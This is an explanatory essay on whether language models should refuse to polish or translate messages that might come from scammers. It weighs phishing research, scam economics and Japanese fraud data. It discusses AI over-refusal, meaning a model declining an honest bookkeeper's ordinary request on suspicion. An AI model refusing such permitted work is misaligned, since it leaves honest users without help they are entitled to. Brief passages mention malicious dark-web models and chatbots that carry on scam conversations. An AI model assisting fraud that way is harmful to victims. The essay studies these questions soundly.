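# Should AI models refuse to polish or translate text for possible scammers?

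## What fluency help is and what refusing it would mean

Fluency help means correcting, rephrasing or translating text so that it reads as if a competent native speaker wrote it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this for anyone who asks. Honest people use it constantly, especially when writing in a second language. Fraudsters use it too, because many of them write poorly in the language of their targets. The companies that build these models therefore have to decide whether a model should ever decline to fix or translate a message because the person asking might be a scammer.

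Take a payment reminder:

> Dear Sir, the invoice 2217 is not payed since 14 days. Please you make the transfer until Friday. With thanks.

A bookkeeper at a small furniture maker pastes a three-sentence payment reminder into a chatbot and asks for correct English. Her customer has received the chairs but hasn't paid. The same afternoon, a scammer pastes in the same three sentences. He plans to attach a forged invoice with his own account number on it and send it to a company that buys from the furniture maker. The chatbot gives both of them the same text: "Dear Sir, Invoice 2217 is now 14 days overdue. Please make the transfer by Friday. Thank you."

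The corrected text is identical, so it does not show which sender means harm. The lie is in the invoice, the account number and the sender's name, none of which the model has seen. Reading the wording more closely would not help much either. In the 2026 version of *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues surveyed 56 papers on phishing text (messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access) written by language models. They point out that the features of style and persuasion researchers use to describe such text also appear in harmless messages and do not directly indicate a criminal purpose.

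The case would be different if the man had written, above his three sentences, that the company owes him nothing and that he wants to pass for its supplier. That would be stated intent, a harmful purpose that the user reveals in the request or the conversation. A refusal would then rest on evidence and wouldn't affect honest bookkeepers. The hard case is a reminder with no other context, or with only weak hints of fraud such as bad grammar, a deadline and a request for money, all of which the bookkeeper's message also has.

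The case for refusal is clearer for dangerous technical information. Instructions for making a nerve agent are a hazard whoever reads them. The model would be supplying what the requester lacks, few honest people need it, and a company can name the topic in advance and train its model to withhold it. With fluency help, the user supplies the content and the model changes only its form, so there is no hazardous content to list. The worst case is also less severe. One working recipe could kill thousands of people, which may justify refusing many honest chemists, whereas one well-spelled payment reminder from a scammer costs a company the price of an order of chairs. But fraud is common enough that the losses add up. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), from the international police organisation, cites an estimate of $442 billion in losses worldwide in 2025.

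### Four kinds of help

A fraudster can get several quite different services from a language model:

- Correcting or translating the user's own text. The user has written the reminder and the model fixes the English.
- Drafting from a brief. The user asks for a polite note about an overdue invoice and the model composes it.
- Tailoring a message to a named target. The model works facts about one particular person or company into the text.
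- Conducting the conversation. The model answers the victim's replies itself, for as long as the fraud lasts.

The question of whether to refuse fluency help covers correcting, translating, and drafting that is close to correcting. The line between correcting and drafting is blurry, since someone who types six broken words and asks for "good English" gets something between the two. Tailoring and conducting are separate questions, because they involve the model doing some of the fraudster's research or talking.

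A tailored scam may depend very little on grammar. In *Spear-phishing*, the journalist Faye Lipson told readers of the British consumer organisation Which? in October 2026 about an email from a supposed HR manager at an overseas university, inviting her to give a paid guest lecture. It praised her reporting and described her expertise accurately, down to her work on scams and consumer data. Lipson thinks the fraudsters almost certainly used AI to build the profile behind it. This is spear phishing, which means phishing tailored to one recipient, rather than sending the same fake bank notice to thousands of people. The English was excellent, but the email's appeal came from the research, which copy-editing could not have supplied.

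In romance-baiting, fraudsters send weeks of friendly or romantic messages to lead a victim into a fake investment, often through an app that they control and that displays invented profits. The older name is "pig butchering", from the fraudsters' own talk of fattening their victims, but INTERPOL (2024) asked people to drop it because it stigmatises the victims. A model that translates messages a person has written is giving fluency help, while a chatbot that keeps up the courtship by itself is conducting the conversation. News stories about "AI in a romance scam" may refer to either use, and the two call for different rules.

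Much of the evidence that people quote about polished scam text concerns tailoring or conversation rather than proofreading. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* opens with chatbots that fix clunky grammar in scam messages, but a few paragraphs later the danger it describes is chatbots that compile dossiers on the sales teams of every Fortune 500 company and use them to write customised emails. The people it quotes work for security firms, which sell defences. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of internet crime, likewise focuses on personalised stories, more convincing impersonation and conversation scripts for call-centre operators.

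Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as fraud without AI, a figure INTERPOL repeats. The estimate covers AI-enabled fraud in general, not just polishing and translation, and the technology INTERPOL describes ranges from cloned voices to software agents that plan whole campaigns. The gangs that buy such tools may also have already been richer and better organised than those that don't.

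In their introduction, Chen and colleagues cite an industry figure that up to 54% of recipients click the link in phishing messages from AI-enabled operations, compared with roughly 12% for traditional ones. The figure compares whole operations, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from better sentences. Later in the survey, they warn against treating fluent output as evidence of effective phishing, because few of the studies they read measured whether anyone clicked, gave up a password or paid.

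*More than 80% of email scams now use AI* (Catalan News, 2026) cites a figure from Catalonia's cybersecurity agency that 82.6% of emails with malicious links involve AI-generated content. Even if that is right, it measures how often AI is used, not whether the AI-generated text makes the emails fool more people.

### The missing spelling mistakes

Apart from tailoring and conversation, there is still the familiar claim that poor writing used to give scam messages away and that AI has ended this. Paul Gowdridge repeated it in *Fraud and AI* (Gowdridge, 2026) on 23 November 2026. He is chief financial officer of the University of Leicester, the sort of person invoice fraudsters would like to reach. He writes that bad spelling, odd phrasing or dubious links used to give many phishing emails away, and that AI is changing this.

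US authorities say much the same. According to the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), foreign criminals who target Americans use AI translation to limit their grammatical and spelling errors. The CFTC's *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, from the regulator of US derivatives markets, adds that such errors may have raised suspicion in the past. Translation is only one of five uses of AI text on the FBI's list. The others are fake social media profiles, faster message writing, content for fraudulent websites and chatbots that prompt victims to click on malicious links.

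The claim is plausible as a description of what scam messages now look like, but it doesn't establish how many more people pay. Fixing the errors would lead more people to pay only if the errors had been protecting readers, and there is a theory that they helped the fraudster instead. Official advice also differs on whether to look for errors. The European Banking Authority's consumer leaflet, *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), still tells people to check messages for spelling mistakes. The FBI's tips to the public don't mention spelling. Their recommendations include hanging up and calling the bank on a number the person has looked up independently.

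Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Axios that real messages contain grammatical errors too, "because people are bad at writing." If so, a reader who distrusts every misspelled email will also distrust a bookkeeper's legitimate reminder, which gives the bookkeeper a good reason to want it corrected.

The claim probably holds best for languages with few speakers. Rachel Tobac, who tests companies' defences by attacking them with their permission, told Axios about a client in Iceland that had never worried about phishing before, because only about 350,000 people speak Icelandic comfortably. Few criminals could write to its staff in Icelandic, so a model would let them send messages they otherwise couldn't, as well as polish ones they would have sent anyway.

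### What a refusal could prevent

A fraudster whom a model refuses to help may still have translation software, a hired writer or another model. The refusal therefore prevents only the marginal uplift, which is the harm he would do with the model's help minus the harm he would do with the next best tool.

Suppose, with invented figures, that he sends his reminder to 500 companies. Four pay if he writes in his own English, seven if he uses translation software, and eight if he uses a language model. His fluency uplift, the added success he gets from better language alone, is 8 − 4 = 4 payments. The marginal uplift is 8 − 7 = 1. A refusal can save one company, because the other seven would still have paid if he had used translation software. If a second model of the same quality will help him, his baseline rises to eight and the refusal saves no companies. Such substitutes exist even for people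 whom every reputable company turns away. Europol calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models, which are built or adapted to work without ethical restrictions.

The opposite error is over-refusal, which means declining a request that is in fact harmless. A model over-refuses every time it declines to help the bookkeeper, however suspicious her grammar looks.

At first glance, there is a good case for refusing. Invoice fraud usually falls under business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate a company's email accounts and get its employees to transfer money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. If clumsy wording makes even a few accounts clerks call to check an invoice, a model that fixes the wording removes a useful warning. A refusal delays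 an honest writer by a few minutes, a much smaller harm than the year's profit a victim may lose. Morally, too, a human translator who suspected that a client's invoice was forged would refuse the job, and would not be much swayed by hearing that another translator would take it.

Nobody knows how much of the $3 billion involved AI, let alone AI proofreading. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives about $30.3 million for business email compromise involving AI, or 1% of the total. But IC3's analysts applied that label only when the complainant mentioned AI. A victim may notice a strange voice on the phone but won't notice that a stranger's spelling has been fixed, so the figure is close to useless for judging whether AI proofreading plays a large or small role.

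The large majority of people who ask for this help are honest, and a rule against helping "possible scammers" would fall on anyone who writes about money in bad English, as the bookkeeper does for her job. A fraudster needs much more than good grammar: a forged invoice, a believable sender's address, a bank account to receive the transfer and a way to launder the money. If a refusal delays an honest writer by only a few minutes because she can get her three sentences corrected elsewhere, it delays the fraudster no longer, and he has more to gain from the effort.

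These two cases differ mostly on facts, and a test of proportionality shows which facts matter. A refusal is proportionate if it reduces harm, no milder measure would work, and it prevents more harm to victims than it causes to honest users.

How much harm refusing prevents, if any, depends on how fluent scammers' text would be without the model's help and whether more fluent text brings in more victims.

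A milder option is account-level enforcement, in which a company finds and bans abusive users based on their pattern of use and outside leads, but doesn't refuse individual requests. Other protections lie outside the model and work just as well against scams written in perfect English. Tobac says that her own test attacks typically fail when somebody phones or texts the supposed sender to check, or when the target uses a password manager or a second login step.

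Does refusing prevent more harm than it does to honest users? That depends partly on how a refusal affects someone who relies on the help, and on how many honest senders a model turns away for each fraudster it stops.

Answering these questions requires looking beyond the reminder to cases: old scam letters full of errors, machine-translated fraud, phishing experiments, scam compounds, North Korean job applicants, honest second-language writers, court decisions about ordinary services sold to wrongdoers, and two AI companies' written rules.

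## Misspelled scam letters: do language errors hurt the fraudster?

Bad writing might help a fraudster rather than expose him. People who argue this usually cite a paper about a different giveaway, the word "Nigeria". The classic Nigerian scam email offers the reader a share of a fortune and later asks for fees to release it. By 2011 the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Yet 51% of the emails on one website that catalogues them placed the money in Nigeria, and another 34% placed it elsewhere in West Africa. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why scammers who make up the rest of the story don't also choose a less suspicious country. He concluded that naming Nigeria saves them work.

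### Why a crude letter can pay

Sending the first email takes a fraudster almost no effort, but he has to write back to the people who reply, and sometimes phone them. Most of them will never pay, because they recognize the scam or lose their nerve at the bank. He can't tell these people from future victims by their email addresses, so he has to use the wording of the first email to filter them out. If the story strikes nearly everyone as absurd, few people answer, but a larger share of those who do will pay.

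Herley expresses this as a formula for the expected profit:

> profit = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

- N is the number of people who receive the letter.
- d is the share of them who are viable, meaning that they would pay if the fraudster worked on them.
- t is the share of viable people whom the letter catches, and G is the gain from each.
- f is the share of everyone else who reply, and C is the cost of handling one of them.

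A more believable letter raises both t and f. Making it more believable is worthwhile as long as the extra payers bring in more than the extra time-wasters cost. The best letter is the one at which these amounts are equal, where t rises by (1 − d)/d × C/G for each unit rise in f. That number grows when victims are rarer or replies cost more, and when it is large, the fraudster should be choosy.

In one of Herley's examples, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a wasted reply, and the fraudster can rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. He does best by pursuing 82% of the viable people if one person in ten is viable, but only 34% of them if one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

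Here is an invented mailing to 100,000 people, in which each payer yields $2,000:

| | Polished letter | Crude letter |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | 60 | 40 |
| Time-wasters | 3,000 | 200 |
| Income | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit at $50 per time-waster | −$30,000 | $70,000 |
| Profit at $1 per time-waster | $117,000 | $79,800 |

At $50 each, 3,000 time-wasters cost $150,000, more than the polished letter brings in. Polishing the crude letter adds 20 payers, worth $40,000, and 2,800 time-wasters, so polishing is profitable if each time-waster costs less than about $14 to handle ($40,000 ÷ 2,800). Cheaper labour or a chatbot that answers the replies could bring the cost below that.

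The fraudster's profit is a poor measure of the harm he does. With the polished letter, he takes $120,000 from 60 people, however much the replies cost him. If each time-waster cost him $50, a fraudster who had a language model fix his letter would rob more people but lose money. He would presumably return to the crude letter if he worked out why he was losing money.

At $50 per time-waster, the crude letter is more profitable only because it drives away 93% of the time-wasters and just a third of the payers. If it drove away a third of each, leaving 40 payers and 2,000 time-wasters, it would lose $20,000. At $1 per time-waster, it would earn $78,000, well below the polished letter. So the theory depends on how much more crudeness deters time-wasters than payers, and Herley has no data on that. He doesn't measure any real scammer's replies, costs or income, and he calls the circulating estimates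 of victims and earnings "little better than speculation".

### From an absurd story to bad spelling

Herley's argument is about the choice of story. He never mentions spelling or grammar as a filter, and even credits the scammers with "mastery of a language that is non-native for a majority of Nigerians". Others have stretched the argument to cover spelling. In *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, a post for the University of St Andrews' IT service, Reid (2019) tells readers that scammers know what works, "including the occasional spelling and grammar mistake", and then cites Herley.

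Misspellings may also drive away careful readers who would have backed out later, but they probably sort people less well than an absurd story does. Someone who believes that a stranger wants to share stolen millions will probably believe the next email too, whereas a reader can miss a wrong verb form just because he is reading on a phone or in a second language.

The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls even the argument about the story a tautology. It argues that scammers exploit a particular bias, which leaves victims confident despite warnings from friends, family and banks. That is a fair objection to the word "gullible", but a weaker one to the formula, which works whatever makes people pay, provided that the crude letter's replies contain a larger share of payers. But if the bias is something like hope of sudden wealth, it is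 hard to see why bad grammar would pick out the people who have it.

The model also fits schemes that need long correspondence, such as the Nigerian letter or romance-baiting, much better than other frauds. Even in these schemes, it applies only to the first message. Once a promising victim has replied, the fraudster wants to keep her, and clumsy English in later messages can only put her off. A romance-baiter could therefore rationally send a crude opening message and want fluent translation for the rest.

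Using misspellings to filter out skeptical readers is of little use in phishing that relies on a link. A fake bank page records whatever people type into it, and the fraudster loses nothing when a visitor leaves without typing. Herley gives spam as an example where C, the cost of attacking each target, is close to zero, and says there is then little point in restraint. Emptying the accounts afterwards does take work, but misspellings in the email don't help the thief identify which accounts will be easy to empty.

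The forged payment reminder is closer to link phishing than to the Nigerian letter. A company that recognizes the forgery will ignore it or phone the real supplier, and neither takes up any of the fraudster's time. He therefore has no reason to want language errors, and if they make clerks suspicious, correcting them helps him.

The best evidence on whether fraudsters choose their errors or just write badly comes from *F for Fake* (2011), in which Blythe, Petrie and Clark analysed 100 phishing emails that an online archive had collected over a few days in October 2009. Of these emails, 82% posed as banks or building societies. Half contained one or two obvious errors, 11% had three or more, and 38% had none. The most common mistakes were missing or misused definite articles, wrong tenses and wrong word forms, such as "we advice you".

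Those are typical second-language mistakes, and they turned up mostly in fake bank notices, where a filter would gain the sender nothing. Many of the clean emails contained text from genuine advertisements for banking or security services. The senders probably wrote as well as they could and copied better English when they found it. A few writers of Nigerian letters may have planted mistakes on purpose, but the errors can be explained without that theory. The FBI reports that foreign criminals now use AI translation to limit their mistakes, which also fits the simpler explanation.

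### How readers react to errors

Few studies isolate the effect of language errors on a scam's success. To do so, researchers would have to show people the same message with and without errors, but most phishing research compares emails that differ in many ways at once.

In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of spelling on its own, though not in scam messages. They asked 100 English-speaking adults in the UK to rate short posts about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of an online health forum. Each post had versions with zero, two and five typing errors, and each person read nine posts with a mix of error counts. On a scale from 0 (completely untrustworthy) to 100, two errors lowered the rating by 5.9 points and five errors by 13.5. With errors held constant, the most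 and least trusted posts differed by 28.6 points, so the effect of five errors was nearly half as large as the largest difference due to content.

This is good evidence that errors make readers trust a text less, but weaker evidence about fraud. The errors were typos, such as "pisitive" and "theere", rather than the grammatical mistakes of someone writing in a foreign language. The participants also had no money at stake, and a reader who rates a message 13 points lower may still pay the invoice.

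Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015) came closer to the real task in *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues to Differentiate Between Phishing and Genuine Emails?*, but their result was less clear. Five experts rated 25 phishing and 25 genuine emails for language irregularities on a five-point scale. Phishing emails averaged 2.35 and genuine ones 1.62, so errors were more common in phishing, but even the phishing average was below the midpoint. The researchers then re-examined an earlier experiment in which 59 students, who had not been told it was about phishing, sorted the same emails. Keeping a genuine email or deleting a phishing one counted as correct.

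The students correctly handled 43% of the emails that contained errors, compared with 55% of those without. This counts against the idea that misspellings reliably protect readers, but it doesn't show that errors help fraudsters. The emails were real, so those with errors also differed in other ways, such as how personal they were, and Parsons and colleagues say their results can't isolate the influence of any single cue.

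People say they look for mistakes. In a 2007 study reviewed by Parsons and colleagues, participants asked to point out deceptive elements in phishing emails named spelling, grammar and design as the most important. They may behave differently in their own inboxes. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes a university test in which researchers planted clues such as spelling errors in every phishing email, and many people clicked anyway. The researchers speculate that for many users the clues weren't decisive. They had no error-free version for comparison, so they couldn't say how many more people would have clicked on one.

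Trials that compare AI-written emails with human ones don't isolate the effect of language errors because, as Chen and colleagues note, a language model can alter vocabulary, style and persuasion all at once. The evidence suggests that errors reduce trust in a message somewhat, and that correcting them probably helps most frauds in which replies take little effort to handle. Nobody has measured how many extra victims result.

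### The advice to look for mistakes

Staff training still covers spelling, as does consumer advice such as the European Banking Authority's. The NIST Phish Scale, a US government method for rating how hard a training email is to detect, lists spelling and grammar irregularities among its 23 cues. By contrast, King (2026), writing for the technology vendor Usherwood, calls it a myth that most phishing emails still contain mistakes, but gives no count.

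Existing counts don't settle how common errors are. *Peering into the Phish Bowl* (Neil, Dawkins and colleagues, 2023) found irregularities in 50 of 59 phishing emails (85%) from the public collections of three American colleges. People had reported these emails, and the researchers point out that such a collection contains only the phishing that people detected. If errors help people notice phishing, the collection will miss well-written emails. The archive that Blythe and colleagues used also relied on reports, yet more than a third of its emails had no errors, thirteen years before ChatGPT.

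Advice to be suspicious of misspelled messages may easily lead readers to assume that well-written ones are safe. AI polishing makes that assumption dangerous and the advice itself close to useless.

An accounts clerk might receive 1,000 payment reminders, ten of them fraudulent, and phone the supplier whenever she sees a language error. If six of the ten frauds contain errors, roughly the share that Blythe and colleagues found, and one in ten honest reminders does too, she makes 105 calls and catches six frauds. If the fraudsters then correct their English, she makes 99 calls, all about honest reminders, and catches no frauds, so an error is now, if anything, a sign that the reminder is real.

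If the fraudsters had no substitute for the model, a refusal would still let the clerk catch those six frauds. But it would also leave more honest reminders misspelled, so the clerk would have to make more calls to find the six frauds.

Other cues are more reliable. In expert ratings collected by Parsons and colleagues, the apparent legitimacy of the links separated phishing from genuine emails far more sharply than spelling did. Zhuo and Recomendable (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, tracked people's eyes as they read emails and found that those who paid attention to the sender were less likely to fall for phishing. Looking at the visible text of a link, which can hide a different address, made people more likely to fall for it. *The Geometry of Suspicion*, a 2026 eye-tracking paper, adds that people may check a cue without understanding what it means, so advice to look at the sender needs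 to explain what a wrong address looks like.

Even checking the sender's address doesn't expose the fraud when criminals have broken into the supplier's real email account. If a clerk phones the supplier on a number she already has whenever a reminder gives new bank details, she has a chance of catching all ten frauds, including the four that were well written from the start.

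## Machine translation in fraud, and phishing in Japan

Fraudsters were using machine translation for their emails well before chatbots could do it. In February 2023 Abnormal Security, which sells email protection, described two groups it had named Midnight Hedgehog and Mandarin Capybara. Both posed as a company's senior executives. Midnight Hedgehog asked finance staff for an urgent payment, typically of $17,000 to $45,000, and Mandarin Capybara asked personnel departments to send the executive's salary to a new account. Together they wrote in at least 13 languages, including Danish, Estonian, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish.

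According to Abnormal, the groups relied on ordinary online tools such as Google Translate. Both had been active since early 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sums are what the groups asked for, not what anyone paid, and Abnormal sells protection against such emails. But a gang is unlikely to keep using a method for two years if it never earns anything, so machine translation was probably good enough to fool at least some victims.

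Some fraudsters use people instead of machine translation. *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), the yearly cybercrime report of Japan's police agency (警察庁), mentions people who accept an invitation from someone they met online, travel abroad and end up having to work in organised fraud. It also describes gangs that phone a Japanese company while posing as its bank, sometimes starting with a recording before a person takes over. The caller, who presumably speaks Japanese, gets an employee's email address, sends a link and talks the employee through a fake banking site.

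Hiring a translator is cheap for a fraudster who can reuse the text. If one notice costs $100 to translate and goes to a million people, the translation costs a hundredth of a cent per email. He can also copy a real bank's notice, as some of the senders in Blythe and colleagues' collection did, since it is already in good English, Icelandic or Japanese. Hiring is much less practical for someone who writes individual letters, because he needs the translator again whenever a victim replies.

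### What a chatbot adds

Axios described older tools like Google Translate as often too literal and unable to capture grammar and tone. The criticism of tone is more justified than the criticism of grammar, which was out of date for widely spoken languages. Google had moved Japanese and several others to neural networks in 2016, which made their translations far more fluent.

Suppose the bookkeeper sends her payment reminder to a customer in Osaka. Translation software will turn "Please make the transfer by Friday" into grammatical Japanese. A Japanese company would usually phrase the request more softly and add an apology in case the customer has already paid. The bookkeeper doesn't know this, so she doesn't write an apology, and the software won't add one. A chatbot may well add one if she explains that she is writing to a good customer who is late, and it can do the same for a fraudster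 who forges the reminder.

*Old School vs. New School*, an undated post by Splunk, which sells security software, compared generative AI tools with older online translators. Splunk's researchers wrote three spear-phishing emails in English, and four security professionals translated them into Chinese, Korean, Farsi and Russian. Three generative AI tools and two older translators then turned these versions back into English. A hundred people read ten of the results and guessed whether AI had translated each one. They were right 48% of the time, about the same as chance.

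The readers should have done better if the older translators had left obvious traces. But the readers were guessing which tool had produced the text, not whether they would trust it, and one email can be more persuasive than another without seeming more AI-written. The emails also started out in English, so some of the English phrasing probably survived being translated into another language and back. A letter written in Russian is harder to translate. Splunk's researchers noticed that some of the AI tools handled nuances better, but their measurements of grammar, readability and urgency didn't establish which kind of tool was better overall.

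The FBI's December 2024 warning about AI translation is the clearest official statement of the concern, but it doesn't compare chatbots with translation software or estimate how many people used to avoid scams because they spotted language errors. In a holiday warning a year later, the FBI said it had received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025, covering nearly every type of fraud, according to DeltaPlex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* (2025). Like IC3's loss figures, that count includes only cases in which victims noticed the AI.

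Criminals who target Japan use AI for translation. In May 2025, Indian investigators working with the Japanese police arrested six people over support scams, in which a fake virus alert tells victims to phone a number for paid "help". Japan's National Police Agency (警察庁) says the group used generative AI to choose its targets, create the pop-up alerts and translate into Japanese. AI translation may not have helped the gang more than older software would have, because a virus alert is among the easiest fraud texts to translate.

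### Phishing in Japan

Japan offers a rough natural experiment. It is a rich country whose language few foreigners can read, and many people assumed that this kept foreign fraudsters out. If chatbots removed that barrier, phishing should have risen sharply after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry body whose members include banks, counts the phishing messages that the public reports to it. Takahiro Kato chairs its steering committee, and 加藤 (Kato, 2026), in *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策*, gives these yearly totals:

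| Year | Reports | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | |
| 2020 | 224,676 | 4.0 times |
| 2021 | 526,504 | 2.3 times |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 1.8 times |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | 1.2 times |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 1.4 times |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 1.4 times |

Phishing reports in Japan rose 17-fold from 2019 to 2022 and 2.5-fold from 2022 to 2025. The slowest growth came in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The later rise was larger in absolute terms, about 1.5 million reports against 0.9 million, so chatbots may have contributed. But phishers were already writing enough Japanese in 2022 to prompt nearly a million reports that year.

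The earlier surge has explanations unrelated to language. 平塚 (Hiratsuka, 2025) explains in *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向（2025年版）* that JPCERT/CC, the Japanese security organisation that receives the reports, saw criminals start sending mail in bulk around 2018. The pandemic then pushed fraudsters away from face-to-face scams and copied bank cards, while more people shopped online by smartphone. Few Japanese companies had set up the checks that stop a stranger from sending mail in their name, and Japan's spam filters were weaker than those in Europe and America.

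Growth picked up again in late 2024. Adnkronos' *4.2 B. Yen Stolen in Online Fraud in Japan in 1st Half* (2025) puts the first half of 2025 at 1,196,314 reports, about twice as many as in the same months of 2024. This implies roughly 600,000 reports in the first half of 2024 and 1.1 million in the second. The jump came almost two years after ChatGPT's release, around the time a new product for phishers went on sale.

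That product was FishingMaster, a phishing kit, which is ready-made software for running fake websites. *Beyond CoGUI*, by Liu, Song and colleagues, traces its history. The seller opened a Telegram channel in September 2024 and by the end of the year was advertising templates for more than 40 Japanese services. The kit and its successors eventually covered over 70 Japanese brands. A buyer chose a brand, connected the template to a web address and had a fake Japanese site without writing any Japanese. In January 2025 about 500 of the kit's control panels were running at once. One advertisement, in Chinese, presented stealing from the Japanese as revenge for the Second World War.

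The kit's seller may have used a chatbot to write the templates, or he may have copied real websites or known Japanese. Liu and colleagues found that he followed Japanese news closely to keep the templates current. If he did use a chatbot, it could have refused only while he was preparing a few dozen templates, because his customers had no need to ask a model for Japanese. The emails that lead people to such sites can be just as standardised. Kato (加藤) shows mass mailings that use the same text for different companies, with only the brand changed.

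The sharp fall in reports in February 2026 is even harder to explain by language, because phishers could still use the same chatbots as in January. The council credits the disabling of malicious proxies and botnets, which are networks of other people's devices that criminals use to send mail. Mail that appeared to come from China through such networks dropped from about 70% of the total to 5%.

China's New Year holiday may explain part of that fall, if many of the senders were taking time off. The security firm Proofpoint saw phishing emails to Japan drop from 1.3 million a day to about 350,000 between 15 and 23 February, according to ThreatCluster's *Phishing Attacks Against Japan Drop Over 70% During Lunar New Year Holidays* (2026). But the numbers were low again long after the holiday. emailexpert's *Japan's anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* (2026) gives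 72,370 reports for June, about a third of the 224,693 that the council received in September 2025.

The technical data can't show how many of these criminals already read Japanese. Japanese police figures for the first half of 2026, reported in MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026), place 45% of the identified servers behind phishing emails in China, 14% in Japan and 10% in Brazil. In June, 75% of the phishing mail received at the council's own monitoring addresses came from American IP addresses. Criminals rent or hijack servers wherever it suits them, so a server's location doesn't show who wrote the email.

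Phishing reports in Japan doubled between 2023 and 2025, but the losses most closely tied to phishing, from credit card fraud and unauthorised online bank transfers, fell slightly from a combined ¥62.8 billion or so to ¥61.4 billion. Better card security may have held these losses down, and thieves had also found another target in 2025.

### The hijacked brokerage accounts

That target was the online brokerage account. The criminals first used their own accounts to buy a little-traded stock cheaply. Then they logged in to other people's accounts with passwords from fake broker websites, sold the owners' holdings and used the money to buy the same stock. These purchases pushed up the price, and the criminals sold their own shares. Brokers had strict checks on transfers to a bank, but many let anyone with an ID and password trade.

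The Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026), a monthly table of these hijackings, puts fraudulent sales and purchases at about ¥305 billion in April 2025 alone. The police total for the year is ¥740.8 billion, close to $5 billion. These figures measure turnover, though headlines often treat them as losses. If a thief sells shares worth ¥1 million and buys others for ¥1 million, the table records ¥2 million. The victim still owns the new shares and loses only as much as their price then falls.

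The table below sets the number of fraudulent trading cases beside the council's count of phishing messages that posed as brokers.

| Month in 2025 | Reported broker phishing | Fraudulent trading cases | Cases per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 62,878 | 3,027 | 48 |
| May | 73,911 | 2,440 | 33 |
| June | 29,895 | 920 | 31 |
| July | 55,023 | 929 | 17 |
| December | 11,430 | 116 | 10 |

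There were far fewer fraudulent trades per reported message in December than in April. Brokers had changed their logins in the meantime, while chatbots had not got worse at Japanese. Hiratsuka (平塚) notes that by 7 July, 79 brokers had decided to require a second login step. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a thief can use a password weeks after stealing it and brokers also got better at spotting odd trades.

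The second step didn't end the problem at once. Some fake sites also ask for the one-time code and use it on the real site within seconds, and from July phishers sent emails urging customers to set up the new login. *多要素認証の必須化後も減っていない「証券口座乗っ取り」の現状* (2025), by the security company Trend Micro, reported in its title that the hijackings had not declined. They have declined since then, and the June 2026 total was ¥1.1 billion, less than 1% of the peak.

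The number of broker phishing reports may have depended partly on a single supplier. The seller of the phishing kit FishingMaster panicked after security companies published analyses of it, and shut it down on 22 and 23 May. Reports fell by more than half in June. The kit returned under a new name on 18 June, and reports nearly doubled in July. This could be a coincidence, since pirated copies kept working and other kits were on sale, but no language model release fits the timing of the fall and rise as closely.

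Phishers also targeted weak logins before they had chatbots to help them. Kato (加藤) lists two earlier waves in Japan that exploited services protected only by a password, one against a life insurer in 2021 and another against smartphone payments in 2022. Trend Micro adds that criminals have attacked brokerage accounts in a similar way in Europe, the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Vietnam. Customers of American brokers were never protected by a language that few foreign scammers could write.

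Trend Micro says scam messages and fake sites are now worded so well that people struggle to spot anything unnatural. That may be true, and chatbots may be part of the reason. To find out, someone would have to grade the Japanese in phishing samples from 2019 and 2025, then test whether the better-written messages collected more passwords. Counts of reports and trades don't measure the quality of the writing or its effect, but they can show that the surge began too early for chatbots to have started it, and that hijackings could collapse while good machine-written Japanese remained available to everyone.

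### From translation software to a chatbot

For short notices in major languages, a chatbot seems to be only a small improvement on translation software. Splunk's readers couldn't tell the two apart in English translated from Chinese, Korean, Farsi or Russian. Ordinary translation software was enough for the groups Abnormal described to write in Polish and Swedish, and phishers were already sending large numbers of messages to people in Japan before ChatGPT came out.

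The improvement from translation software to chatbots is probably larger for small languages. The usual example, Rachel Tobac's Icelandic client, is only one company's fear, with no count of attacks or losses. Estonian, with about 1.1 million speakers, was already on Abnormal's list. Translation software is weaker in small languages because it has fewer translated texts to learn from, and this shortage also affects chatbots. A fair test would put the same message through both kinds of tool in each language and ask native speakers whether they would believe each version.

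The type of fraud may matter more than the language. Japan lost about ¥182.7 billion in 2025 to investment and romance fraud on social media, 44% more than the year before, and these frauds take weeks of messages. A template can't answer a victim's questions about her savings or her late husband, and a translator that misses the tone will miss it in every reply. The police agency (警察庁) traced money from several such cases to cryptocurrency accounts in Nigerian names, and the Nigerian police then arrested suspects there. Someone had kept up those conversations in Japanese, using software, a chatbot or a Japanese accomplice. Losses from internet-enabled fraud in Japan rose another 45% in the first half of 2026, according to MLex, while phishing reports fell. Evidence from scam compounds, where workers use chatbots to translate their messages, is more directly relevant to this kind of fraud.

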